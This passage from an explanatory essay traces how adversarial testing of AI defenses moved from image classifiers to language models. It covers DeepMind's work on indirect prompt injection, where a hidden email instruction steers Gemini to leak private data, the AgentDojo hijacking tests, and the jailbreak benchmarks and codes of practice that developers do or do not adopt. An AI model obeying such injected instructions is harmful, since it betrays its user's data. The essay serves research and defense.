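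The study's findings closely match what Carlini, Tramèr and others found when they re-tested image defenses in 2018 and 2020. In all three studies, designers had tested their defenses with attacks that didn't suit them, and attackers who knew how each defense worked removed most of its apparent robustness with largely familiar methods.

The paper tested twelve published defenses, mostly one at a time, which limits what its result can show about the layered systems that large developers deploy. An attacker on a commercial service may also lose the account after a few suspicious requests. The paper is strongest as a criticism of how researchers support their claims, because a defense that reported near-zero attack success and then failed nine times in ten had plainly not been tested against a serious attack.

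### Google and government evaluators

Google DeepMind had described a similar approach in May 2025, in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*. Several researchers, including Nasr, worked on both this paper and *The Attacker Moves Second*. In the main scenario, Gemini handles a user's email, and a hidden instruction is meant to make it send private information to the attacker. Automated attacks rewrite the instruction repeatedly, using the model's responses to improve it.

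Google runs these attacks continuously on successive versions of Gemini. Some added defenses worked well against the original attacks but much less well against attacks that adapted to them. The team also trained Gemini 2.5 on successful attacks, which made it more resistant, but warned that more capable models are not automatically more secure. Like OpenAI's work with GPT-Red, this use of attacks in training is adversarial training in the sense that Mądry and colleagues introduced for images. But Google generated its attacks beforehand and had no fixed limit like ε to define which ones to cover.

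The US government's AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested a Claude model against prompt injection in January 2025. It used AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. The strongest existing attack hijacked the agent 11% of the time. New attacks developed specifically for this model, with red-teamers from the British institute, raised that to 81%.

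Edoardo Debenedetti, who helped write the RobustBench and JailbreakBench papers, was AgentDojo's lead author, and Tramèr was a co-author. They designed it as an environment to which researchers could add new attacks, rather than as a fixed list. The American test is a clear case of a government using a tool from this group, though the tool reflects Tramèr's view of testing more than the approach used in AutoAttack.

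The UK AI Security Institute hasn't prescribed a standard attack. Its *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards of Frontier AI Systems*, from February 2025, asks developers to build a case in five steps: state what the safeguards must prevent, describe the safeguards, gather evidence that they work, plan how to keep checking them after release, and explain why all this is enough. Red teaming is one of several kinds of evidence.

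This approach suits systems with many layers, because an account ban or a rapid repair counts as part of the defense. But two developers can follow the steps and produce evidence that nobody can compare. Carlini and colleagues' 2019 guidelines had the same limitation, which AutoAttack was meant to address.

### MLCommons and the EU code

The jailbreak benchmark from the MLCommons consortium comes closest to an industry standard for comparing jailbreak resistance. A working group with members from companies and universities develops it as part of AILuminate, the consortium's family of safety tests. MLCommons publishes the method and sample prompts for AILuminate but withholds the official test prompts so that developers can't train on them.

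RobustBench could publish everything because AutoAttack creates new adversarial examples for each network. A fixed list of prompts becomes less useful as a test once it gets into a model's training data. Keeping the prompts secret protects the score, but outsiders must then rely on MLCommons to calculate it. They can use the sample prompts to check the procedure but not a particular result.

A preliminary version of the MLCommons benchmark in October 2025 covered 39 text models, whose safety scores fell by about 20 percentage points on average under attack. This coverage is broad, but it doesn't show that the models' developers have adopted the benchmark. Anthropic doesn't use it in its robustness sections, and OpenAI's section headings don't name it.

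European rules could have encouraged a common test. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardized protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. It also requires them to carry out and document adversarial testing, so it includes both approaches debated in 2020.

The voluntary code of practice that explains these duties, published in July 2025, does not name a fixed attack either, and it sets no required benchmark or passing score. Developers who sign it agree to make their safeguards robust to adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaks, and in many cases to bring in independent outside evaluators. Anthropic lists the code among the rules its compliance framework is meant to satisfy, and hires outside evaluators under that framework. The code has therefore probably done more to support outside testing than to make results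 comparable.

### Tools, leaderboards and independent attacks

AutoAttack was not adopted for language models, since it changes pixel values and needs a classifier's scores, but a few of its designers' other tools were. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion adapted random search from Square Attack for jailbreaks, and JailbreakBench's team reused RobustBench's website code. These are documented links within academic research, but neither tool appears in the developers' robustness sections.

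It is harder to tell whether language-model leaderboards were influenced by RobustBench or only resemble it. JailbreakBench's designers wrote that they modelled it on RobustBench. Gray Swan's benchmark also runs the same attacks on every model, and one organization does the testing. But public rankings of machine-learning models were common long before 2020, so the shared format is weak evidence that Gray Swan or MLCommons took it from RobustBench. Gray Swan updates its attacks as new contests take place, which keeps the test difficult but makes scores from different editions hard to compare.

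The principle that defenses should be tested with strong, independent attacks is the easiest to trace into developers' practice, through Anthropic's citation of Nasr and colleagues. The principle began outside Tübingen and EPFL. In 2017 Carlini and David Wagner, at the University of California, Berkeley, broke ten methods for detecting adversarial examples by designing attacks for each one. Athalye, then at MIT, joined them for the 2018 re-tests, and Tramèr, at Stanford, led the next round. Wieland Brendel, at Tübingen, co-wrote both the 2019 guidelines and the 2020 paper on adaptive attacks.

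Developers have adopted strong attacks more fully than independent testing. Gray Swan and Trajectory Labs are separate companies, but Anthropic reviews the possible breaks and publishes the results in its own card. Anthropic has also invited a wider group to attack its products, and a June 2026 card lists a live bug bounty. RobustBench's maintainers, by contrast, ran the test themselves and let anyone challenge a score.
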